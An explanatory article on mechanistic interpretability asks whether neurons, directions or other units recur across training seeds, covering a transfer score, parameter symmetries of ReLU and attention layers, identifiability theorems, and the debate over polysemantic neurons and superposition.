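# The natural unit of computation in neural networks, and whether it can be carried from one training run to another

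## What a unit of computation is, and what transfer between seeds would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its smallest working part, the neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and a network is a stack of layers.

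Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Researchers have to split the network into parts before they can explain it, and they disagree about which parts to use. A "unit of computation" is whatever kind of part the right split would yield. One way to test a candidate unit is to retrain the network from a different random starting point and check whether the unit reappears and does the same job.

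### A two-step question

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Some layers, called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, consist of ordinary neurons. Others consist of attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

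Suppose a network is prompted for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attention head might carry "Dallas" forward to the end of the prompt, where neurons in a middle layer might write "Texas" into the residual stream and later neurons might read it and raise the logit of "Austin". The network might instead have memorised the answer to the whole question, and it would then give the same output without representing Texas at all.

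To tell the two apart, a researcher has to reach inside. The work behind Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) did so with Claude, the company's own model. The researchers found internal representations of Texas and replaced them with those of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is an intervention: set an internal quantity to a chosen value and observe the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, measure its size as an indirect effect:

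effect = m(x, with z at its natural value) − m(x, with z set to another value)

Here x is the prompt, z is the internal quantity and m is some measure of the output. For the Dallas prompt, a convenient m is the margin, which is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". A swap that changes the margin from 6 to −4 has an effect of 10.

The network learns its Texas representation during training, without anyone designing it. Engineers start with random weights and adjust them in small steps, over a huge body of text, so that the correct next token scores higher. A random number generator supplies the initial weights and shuffles the data, and a single number, the network seed, determines its output. Changing only the network seed leads to different final weights. Two networks trained from different seeds may well both answer "Austin", but they may not both use a representation of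 Texas to get there, and an intervention on "Texas" in one may have no counterpart in the other.

### Instructions and variables in a program nobody wrote

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the variables x and y stand for, and a weight means nothing until we know what the activations it connects stand for. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program therefore has to divide its memory into variables. Olah thinks networks pose an almost identical problem, and that solving it is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

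The analogy is weakened by the fact that nobody chose variables for a trained network, as a programmer does for a program, so the network may not contain a tidy list of them to recover. Olah himself runs into this problem when he tries to define "feature", the usual word for such a variable. Defining a feature as a property of the input that people can name leaves out whatever people don't understand. If a feature can be any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, which comes close to restating the question. Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, still listed how to split networks into atomic units as a central problem.

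Five answers are in play:

- The unit is the single neuron, which is part of the network already and needs no extra tool to find; Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, cites a recent essay by the interpretability company Goodfire that makes the case for many neurons in language models.
- The unit is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
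- The unit is a piece of the weights, since the weights help to implement the mechanism while activations, as Sharkey and colleagues object, only interact with it.
- The unit is a causal variable, such as "the state in question", which a researcher first posits in a simple model of the task and then looks for in whatever combination of activations behaves like it under intervention.
- No unit is uniquely right, and the best choice depends on the purpose of the explanation, which is where Mueller and colleagues come down.

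### Four demands on a definition

A unit should not depend on arbitrary choices in the weights. The residual stream, for example, has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If "coordinate 37 of the stream" counted as a unit, two networks that compute the same function would have different units.

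A unit should also be causally real, meaning that the network's output depends on it. A small classifier called a probe may be able to read "Texas" off the activations even when the network answers from memory and makes no use of Texas. Researchers can test for dependence by changing the activations, though a crude intervention can mislead too. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin of the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the right answer depends on, and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

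Another requirement is coverage, meaning that the units together should account for the whole computation. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another determines its last digit. A researcher who found only the estimating path would have identified a unit with a real causal role but would still have a wrong account of how the model gets to 95. Full coverage is a long way off, as Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

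The last demand is recurrence, that the same unit should turn up in other networks which learned the same task.

The network as a whole meets all four demands. It is causal, it covers everything, rotating its internals doesn't change it, and if training works, different runs produce roughly the same function. But treating the whole network as the unit explains nothing. Full layers have nearly the same defect, and Mueller and colleagues credit them with little explanatory power. The demands are hard to meet only for a definition that divides the network into pieces small enough for a person to follow.

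### The claim that units recur

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made recurrence a research programme under the name universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit here is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues studied image classifiers and had seen some of the same low-level features, including curve detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

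They called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies of "convergent learning" had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would also be correlated, even though they are different features. They thought a proper demonstration would require characterising several features, showing that those features, rather than merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then finding the same weight structure between them in each model.

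How researchers can study neural networks depends on whether the same features recur across them. Olah and colleagues drew a comparison to biology, asking whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different organelles. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue visual features in something like a periodic table. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

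Universality in the 2020 sense spans architectures and datasets. Two training runs that differ only in their seed should be the easiest case, so if a unit doesn't recur there, we have little reason to expect it to recur more widely. Researchers have also moved from asking whether similar features appear in different networks to asking whether a feature taken from one network can have a causal effect in another. According to *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026), Model Alignment Search, a 2025 method by Grant, achieves this kind of causal transfer for the values of variables between networks trained from different seeds.

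### A score for transfer

Cross-seed causal transfer means that an intervention on a unit in network A has the predicted effect in network B, trained from a different seed, after the researcher translates it with a mapping fitted without using that effect. For the Dallas question, the researcher would find the change that turns "Texas" into "California" in A's residual stream, translate it into B's stream, add it there and check whether B answers "Sacramento". The researcher has to fit the mapping on other text that contains no questions about capitals, because a flexible enough mapping could be tuned to make B output "Sacramento" whatever A's unit contained.

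Three effects in B go into the score, measured on the same prompts and with the same margin. M is the effect of the mapped intervention. N is the effect of B's own native intervention, which the researcher finds directly in B with the method already used on A. R is the effect of a random control of the same size. Then

T = (M − R) / (N − R)

and T is 1 if the mapped intervention works as well as the native one, and 0 if it works no better than chance.

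In an example with invented numbers, B prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento" by a margin of 6. B's native swap of Texas for California lowers the margin to −4, so N = 10. A random vector of the same length lowers it to 5, so R = 1. The swap mapped over from A lowers it to −1, so M = 7, and T = (7 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 0.67. Because B now answers "Sacramento", a study that only counted changed answers would record a complete success, even though a third of the above-chance effect did not transfer from A to B.

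An unreliable control makes the score unreliable. If the random vector in this example had produced an effect of 6 and the other two numbers had stayed the same, T would have dropped to 0.25. Swings of this kind happen in practice. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off randomly chosen attention heads as its control. For the language model Pythia 1B, the first random draw gave 36 per cent on the paper's measure, and eight further draws averaged 8 per cent. For OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, the draws stayed within about one percentage point of each other. R should therefore be an average over several draws, and the paper recommends at least five where the effect is large.

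Even a well-averaged random control can be too easy to beat. Yavuz ran a second experiment on two-step questions, one of which goes from *The Lion King* to Simba to the answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") made the model prefer "Simba". Across three models this worked for 28 of 32 questions, while copying random neurons never did. However, copying in the values that the same neurons take on an unrelated two-step question also removed 85 to 92 per cent of the margin, depending on the model, so part of the effect was just disruption. A careful Dallas test would include a similar control, using a mapped vector for an unrelated concept, to measure how far that alone pushes B away from "Austin".

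T is meaningless when N and R are close. This happens either because B has no Texas unit and produces "Austin" another way, or because the native search in B failed to find one. A value of T well above 1 can mean that this search found a poor unit.

### Network seeds and tool seeds

Papers that report "stability across seeds" may have varied either the network seed or the tool seed. The network seed fixes the initial weights and data order of the network under study. The tool seed fixes the randomness in an instrument that a researcher trains on one finished network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Two autoencoders with different tool seeds can produce different lists from the same activations of an unchanged network.

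*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses "seed" in the tool sense. Its three seeds change, among other things, how the prompts are divided into sets and where the search for a causal variable starts. Its conclusions held up under all three, which is reassuring about the method but isn't evidence about a second training run. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the seeds belong to separately trained networks. The same is true in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026), which recombines the weights of two training runs.

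An experiment can easily vary the network and the autoencoder at once. If a researcher trains a fresh autoencoder on each of two networks, A and B, and the lists do not match, the cause may be a difference between the networks or between the autoencoders. A direct check is to train a second autoencoder on A, treat it as though it belonged to another network, and compute T from A to itself. If that gives 0.7, then a score of 0.65 between A and B is close to the best this method allows, and the change of network accounts for very little of the shortfall.

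## How different weights compute the same function

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is a parameter symmetry, and a quantity that no parameter symmetry changes is invariant. When two networks are trained from different seeds, a difference between their weights that a symmetry could have produced is not evidence that they compute differently.

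### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, a bias of 1 (a constant added to the sum) and an outgoing weight of 3, and uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero. On the inputs 2 and 1, its sum is 4, so its activation is 4 and it contributes 12 to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 40 and the contribution is still 40 × 0.3 = 12. On the inputs 0 and 3, the sum is −2 before the change and −20 after it, and ReLU turns both into zero. Any positive factor would leave the neuron's contribution unchanged, but a negative one would make the neuron active on inputs where its activation used to be zero.

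Neurons in the same layer can also swap places without changing the function, provided each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) derive both symmetries for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

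Other nonlinear functions have other symmetries. The S-shaped function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh neuron doesn't change the network's function. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, allows only reordering, not flipping or rescaling.

A researcher therefore can't expect "neuron 37", or a threshold such as "activation above 5", to mean the same thing in another network. But none of these changes mixes two neurons together, which counts in favour of the single neuron as a unit.

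### The wider freedom inside attention heads

An attention head multiplies the residual-stream vector x of the token that receives information by a matrix W_Q, which gives a query. It multiplies the vector y of each token it could read from by W_K, which gives a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

score = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

No nonlinear function is applied between W_Q and W_K, so we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λᵀ)⁻¹W_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, without changing the product W_QᵀW_K. The factors Λᵀ and (Λᵀ)⁻¹ cancel in the middle. In a head of width 1, for example, we can double the query and halve the key.

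The same freedom exists on the output side. The head turns each y into a value vector W_V y, averages the value vectors with weights computed from the scores, and writes the result to the stream through another matrix, W_O. Averaging commutes with multiplication by a matrix, so inserting an invertible matrix after W_V and its inverse before W_O leaves the function unchanged. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) work out when two sets of attention weights define the same function. For one attention layer, the only freedoms are the choice of two invertible matrices per head, one for the scores and one for the values, and the order of the heads, under conditions that exclude special coincidences in the weights.

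GPT-2 small has 144 heads of width 64. Each head can be transformed by two invertible 64 × 64 matrices, and each matrix has 4,096 free entries, so the heads alone contribute 144 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 dimensions along which the weights can change without affecting the output. That is about one per cent of the model's 124 million weights.

Many newer language models have less of this freedom because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then becomes xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y, where R(τ) is the rotation for two tokens that are τ positions apart. The inserted matrices now have to cancel with R(τ) between them, at every distance τ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that they cancel only if Λ commutes with all of these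 rotations. The only remaining freedom within each coordinate pair is one rotation angle and one scale factor.

A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so its query-key freedom drops from 4,096 dimensions to 64. A model of GPT-2 small's shape with RoPE would keep 599,040 free dimensions in its heads, nearly all of them on the value-output side, which RoPE doesn't affect. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses rotations to make weights easier to store at low precision. It doesn't rotate the query-key side because one angle per pair is too little freedom for its method.

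In a GPT-2-style head, none of these changes alters the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V. With RoPE, two heads can have the same W_Qᵀ W_K and still give different scores to tokens some distance apart, so the invariant is the whole family W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K, one matrix for each distance τ.

### Rotating the residual stream

Whether the residual stream can be rotated freely, as Elhage and colleagues describe, depends on how a transformer normalises the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation leaves unchanged because it preserves the vector's length. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which depends on the axes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) describes how folding these gains into the weight matrices that read the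 result makes any rotation or reflection of the stream a symmetry. For a stream of 768 coordinates, this adds 294,528 free dimensions. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so a rotation must also leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

Rotating the stream by a matrix U changes the entries of W_Qᵀ W_K, since the product becomes U W_Qᵀ W_K Uᵀ. The attention scores don't change, because the vectors on either side rotate too. Adding a vector v to the original network's stream has exactly the same effect as adding Uv to the rotated network's stream. Under any symmetry, an intervention has the same effect on the network's output for each input, as long as the researcher transforms the intervention along with the weights.

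Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the cosine is still 0. The invertible map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cosine becomes 0.71.

So whether a cosine means anything depends on where you measure it. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the symmetries that act on the stream preserve angles. Inside a head, any invertible map can be applied to the value vectors without changing the function, so the cosine between two of them can take almost any value. In a ReLU layer, rescaling neurons is enough to change the cosine. The activation patterns (1, 1) and (1, 0) have cosine 0.71, and multiplying the second neuron by 10 reduces it to 0.10.

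Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible map just before the last linear layer of trained image classifiers and adjusted that layer's weights to undo it. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. Roughly eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same, an overlap of 0.72 when shared neighbours are divided by all neighbours on either list. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had a smaller cosine change of 0.05 and the same overlap. Cain concludes that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map. This is right for a layer that feeds straight into a linear readout, but it allows too many maps elsewhere, because a map placed before a ReLU usually can't be undone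 after it.

Karasan tested parallel analysis, a method for counting how many directions of variation in a set of activations stand out from chance. The method estimates the chance level by shuffling each coordinate separately across tokens. When Karasan rotated five language models without changing their outputs, the count changed in a median of 79 per cent of cases. Decisions based on the count, about whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer, changed in a median of 26 per cent. Rerunning the analysis with a new random seed changed none of 1,200 such decisions, so testing different seeds did not reveal that the results depended on the arbitrary choice of axes.

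### Related weights, equal functions and equal answers

If a symmetry relates the weights of two networks, the networks give the same output on every input, and therefore agree on any dataset. But networks can agree on a dataset and differ on other inputs, and they can agree on every input without a symmetry relating their weights.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with inputs x and y and three hidden neurons each:

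f = ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

g = ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the difference f − g is (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) + 4, which is zero everywhere. But reordering and rescaling the neurons can't turn one network into the other. At x = 3, y = 1, both networks output −4. In f, only the first neuron is active, with activation 2. In g, the first neuron is off and the other two have activations 4 and 2. Setting the first neuron to zero therefore lowers f by 2 but leaves g unchanged. Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to an intervention on the neuron in the same position.

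This trick needs the three sums to add up to a constant, and a tiny change in one weight can break it. Ramakrishnan proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, an arbitrarily small change to any given weights can produce weights with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. The exceptions still need to be stated carefully. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, summarises an older theorem as ruling out extra symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. That exception doesn't cover this pair, because the three neurons of f have three different boundaries.

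ReLU networks with different numbers of layers can compute the same function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of two such networks, one with one hidden layer and the other with two. No change confined to the weights around a single layer can turn one into the other.

Agreement only on particular data is an even weaker condition. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for changing the weights of a layer that has more hidden neurons than there are inputs in a batch. For a batch of k inputs, the method starts with k neurons whose activations on those inputs are linearly independent. The weights of all the other neurons can then be changed freely, and solving a set of linear equations gives the outgoing weights of the k chosen neurons that compensate for the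 change. The layer's output on the batch stays exactly the same, but its output on other inputs generally changes.

A layer with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, the size used in GPT-2 small, has 4,718,592 weights, excluding biases. On a batch of 1,000 token vectors, the recipe leaves 3,182,592 of them free. It stops working when the batch is too large for the layer, so it can't change the weights while keeping the outputs the same on a training set of billions of tokens. But interpretability experiments often use a few dozen prompts, and two networks that give the same outputs on those prompts may have little else in common.

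### When a function does determine its weights

Sussmann proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, the function a one-hidden-layer tanh network computes determines its weights up to reordering the hidden neurons and flipping their signs. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) restates the conditions for any number of outputs. No neuron may have all-zero incoming weights or all-zero outgoing weights, and no two neurons may have the same incoming weights and bias up to a common sign. A network with three hidden neurons therefore has 2³ × 3! = 48 settings of its weights that compute the same function, all with the same three neurons up to sign. Agreement at finitely many inputs isn't enough to show that two networks compute the same function, but agreement on any open region of inputs, however small, is enough, because tanh is analytic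 and so a network's values in that region determine its values everywhere else.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes what happens when the conditions fail. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so a total of 3 can be split as 1 + 2 in one network and 10 − 7 in another. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. The settings that compute a given function then form a connected set instead of isolated points. If half the neurons would have been enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two settings. Neurons can exchange roles along the way, so the function alone doesn't determine which neuron does what.

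Weights with exact redundancy are infinitely rare among all possible weights. Farrugia-Roberts points out that training may still produce them, because it doesn't pick weights at random and may well favour solutions that need fewer neurons. Near-redundancy also matters in practice, because when two neurons have almost the same incoming weights, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other barely changes the function the network computes.

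Uniqueness is harder to prove for networks with several layers. According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), Fefferman proved the first such theorem, for tanh networks that satisfy some conditions on their structure and weights. For deep ReLU networks, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) that if no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar extended this in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide. Each such architecture has an open set of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling, and sufficiently small changes to these weights preserve that property.

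This does not imply that a trained network lies in such a set. Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of weights for which no neuron can be removed, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often extra symmetries occur in randomly initialised networks. The chance of having none fell towards zero with depth and rose towards one with width and input dimension. Large models are both deep and wide, so this experiment doesn't show which effect dominates in them.

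According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), there is no known general description of the symmetries of ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls identifiability an open problem for stacks of ordinary attention layers. A transformer combines attention with MLP layers and normalisation, so the theorems don't show that two transformers with equal outputs have matching parts.

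### Why two training runs are not copies of each other

If a symmetry related two networks, their logits would be identical on every prompt. Separately trained language models give slightly different logits on almost any prompt, so no exact symmetry relates them. Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion, since the symmetries of GPT-2 small's heads and neurons leave well over 120 million dimensions in which two runs can differ.

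Networks with similar outputs don't in general have similar weights, even up to a symmetry. Bioli and colleagues prove a limited exception for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If the functions computed by a sequence of these networks approach the function of a network with the same width and no redundant neurons, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Combined with uniqueness, this implies that the weights approach the target's weights up to reordering and sign flips. The result includes no rate, so it doesn't establish how close two functions have to be before their weights must be similar.

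Researchers have tested how much of the difference between two runs a symmetry can remove. In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the neurons of one trained network to match another's, then averaged the two networks' weights. Averaging without reordering usually gives a network that performs badly, because neuron 5 in one network has a different role from neuron 5 in the other. After reordering, the loss (the training error) did not rise along the straight line between the weights of two separately trained ResNet image classifiers. They took this as support for the idea that different runs end up in nearly the same basin after reordering, though they also gave a counterexample.

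Reordering alone misses most of the ways to change a transformer's attention weights without changing the function they compute. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) therefore also used rotations of the query-key and value-output spaces to match models before merging them. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligned models in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the whole group has to share a rotation. It found each rotation with an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which picks the rotation or reflection that minimizes the squared distance between two sets of vectors.

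Successful merging is indirect evidence about units, because the averaged network can have a low loss despite many small mismatches between supposedly matching neurons. Merging doesn't involve intervening on a neuron in A and comparing the effect with that of intervening on its partner in B. A best-fitting rotation also exists for any two sets of vectors, even unrelated ones, so we have to measure how well separately trained residual streams match after rotation.

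### How training favours particular axes

The architecture of an MLP layer fixes a set of axes in its hidden part, even before training, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose the inputs to two neurons' ReLUs are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0), and a counterclockwise quarter turn then gives (0, 1). If we rotate first, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so we can't rotate the neurons of an MLP layer freely.

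The residual stream has no such nonlinear function of its own, but the training algorithm can still single out its axes. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradients (the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Its first step therefore depends on little more than the sign of each coordinate of the gradient.

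Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1). Adam moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1) apart from an overall minus sign. An equivalent network whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees has the gradient (2.05, 2.19). Adam again moves along (1, 1), but in the original axes that direction is (1.41, 0). The two networks have therefore moved in different directions, and in general they no longer compute the same function. Plain gradient descent would have made the same update to both networks, measured in the original axes, so they would still compute the same function.

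Shirodkar (2026) shows in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that, in general, Adam's rescaling respects a symmetry only if the symmetry merely reorders coordinates. Shirodkar then built a version of Adam that respects the other symmetries too. On a 12-layer language model trained well past the point of fitting its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this version and 5.88 with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. So the choice among equivalent coordinates can affect which function training finds. This result concerns optimisation and doesn't measure how strongly trained residual streams favour their axes.

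Favoured axes would make it easier to compare networks trained from different seeds. If both networks store their features along coordinate axes, a researcher has to find a reordering of the axes instead of a general rotation. The reordering is still necessary because Adam applies the same update rule to every axis, so the feature on axis 37 in A may be on axis 512 in B.

One could also break the remaining symmetries deliberately, as *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) proposes for the rotations inside attention heads. This would give the heads preferred directions that a person could inspect. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether networks trained from two different seeds would then use the same direction for the same thing.

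### Working only with invariant quantities

An obvious response is to stop using quantities that depend on coordinates. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) propose describing a head by the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V, and a set of token vectors by their dot products with each other, which stay the same under rotation. They allow the query and key matrices only a shared rotation, because they apply the same matrix to both. But multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by its inverse transpose also leaves W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged, so this restriction doesn't weaken the proposal. They acknowledge that RoPE and LayerNorm change this analysis, and they report no experiments.

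These products are clearly better than the separate matrices for describing one network, because they remove differences that don't affect what it computes. They don't provide a way to divide a head further or to match anything across seeds, since two training runs have different products in differently oriented streams. The table of dot products shows how the tokens of one prompt relate to each other, but it no longer contains a single "Texas" direction that one could add to the stream.

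Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies a more invariant object, the knowledge matrix. Near almost every input, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. The knowledge matrix has one row per output class. Each row lists the contribution of every input coordinate (its slope times its value), followed by the constant. The entries in a row sum to that class's logit. The matrix depends only on how the function behaves near that input. It has the same shape for any two networks with the same inputs and classes, so Armenta could compare three quite different image classifiers without aligning them first.

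Armenta acknowledges that nothing in the paper concerns populations of training runs. In a test on detecting manipulated images, ordinary hidden activations outperformed the knowledge matrix with five of six detectors and on all 16 kinds of attack. An attempt to change a classifier's answer by moving in a direction taken from the matrix failed in all 54 cases.

A more basic problem for studying mechanisms is that the knowledge matrix depends only on the function a network computes. At x = 3, y = 1, Ramakrishnan's networks f and g both have the knowledge matrix (3, 1, −8), whose entries add up to their shared output of −4. One network computes this output with its first neuron, and the other with its second and third. An invariant that identifies units must distinguish different routes from input to output while staying the same under arbitrary changes of coordinates.

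## The case for single neurons

Neurons within an MLP layer meet both conditions. Ramakrishnan's networks f and g differ in their neurons, and reordering or rescaling neurons never mixes one with another.

People who favour neurons also argue that an explanation of an MLP layer must eventually account for individual neurons, because everything the layer does beyond a weighted sum happens inside them. Without its nonlinear function, the layer would only take weighted sums of weighted sums, and one matrix could replace it. Comparing neurons across networks also doesn't depend on the random seed of an analysis tool.

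Most recent language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x, passes one of them through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the two:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

If g · x = 2 and u · x = 3, the activation a is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.3. If u · x = −3 instead, a is about −5.3, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Flipping the signs of u and the outgoing weights swaps the positive and negative cases without changing the function. Anyone who compares gated neurons across networks has to allow for these sign flips, but each neuron is still a separate part.

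This argument applies equally to a network with random weights, in which no neuron means anything. It shows that neurons are not an arbitrary way to divide an MLP layer. It does not show whether one neuron does one understandable job, because that depends on what the network learns in training.

### Six features in four neurons

For several years, the evidence seemed to be against treating single neurons as the natural unit of computation. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

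The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Suppose a layer of four neurons has to represent six things. Four neurons form six pairs, so each thing can have its own pair:

- cats activate neurons 1 and 2
- cars activate neurons 1 and 3
- ferns activate neurons 1 and 4
- clocks activate neurons 2 and 3
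- loaves of bread activate neurons 2 and 4
- trumpets activate neurons 3 and 4

The next layer can detect a cat by computing ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the first two neurons. If an active neuron has activation 1, the result is 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five. But neuron 1 now responds to an arbitrary group of cats, cars and ferns, so a researcher who looks for what they have in common will find nothing.

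The scheme fails when features occur together. A photograph of a loaf of bread in a car activates all four neurons, so the next layer detects all six features. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most things a network might need to recognise.

If this is how networks work, the cat feature is the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) and no single neuron is a unit. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such directions. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that someone examining the neurons one by one would miss, even with a correct label for every neuron. Some neurons that had made no sense alone turned out to contribute to interpretable features.

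Still, superposition is only one explanation for why neurons look polysemantic. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what the inputs that activate it have in common.

### The V-shape neuron

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks this is mostly what happened. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, argues that the field misread its own best evidence. The blog thezvi reproduces long extracts, in which Cammarata describes going back to the cat-and-car images and asking what one thing they might show. He saw a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car, seen at an angle, both narrow to a point.

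This reading predicts which other images should activate the neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron fires for foxes and pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and reports that round shapes push the neuron's activation the other way. The dobermann is the most informative case, because a neuron for animal faces should respond to it.

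The idea had a precedent in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article about synthesising images that excite a chosen neuron. The appendix reports that when neurons in the same layer of InceptionV1, known as 4e, react to several concepts, the concepts usually look alike. But it also reports that some neurons in the layer before react to unrelated concepts.

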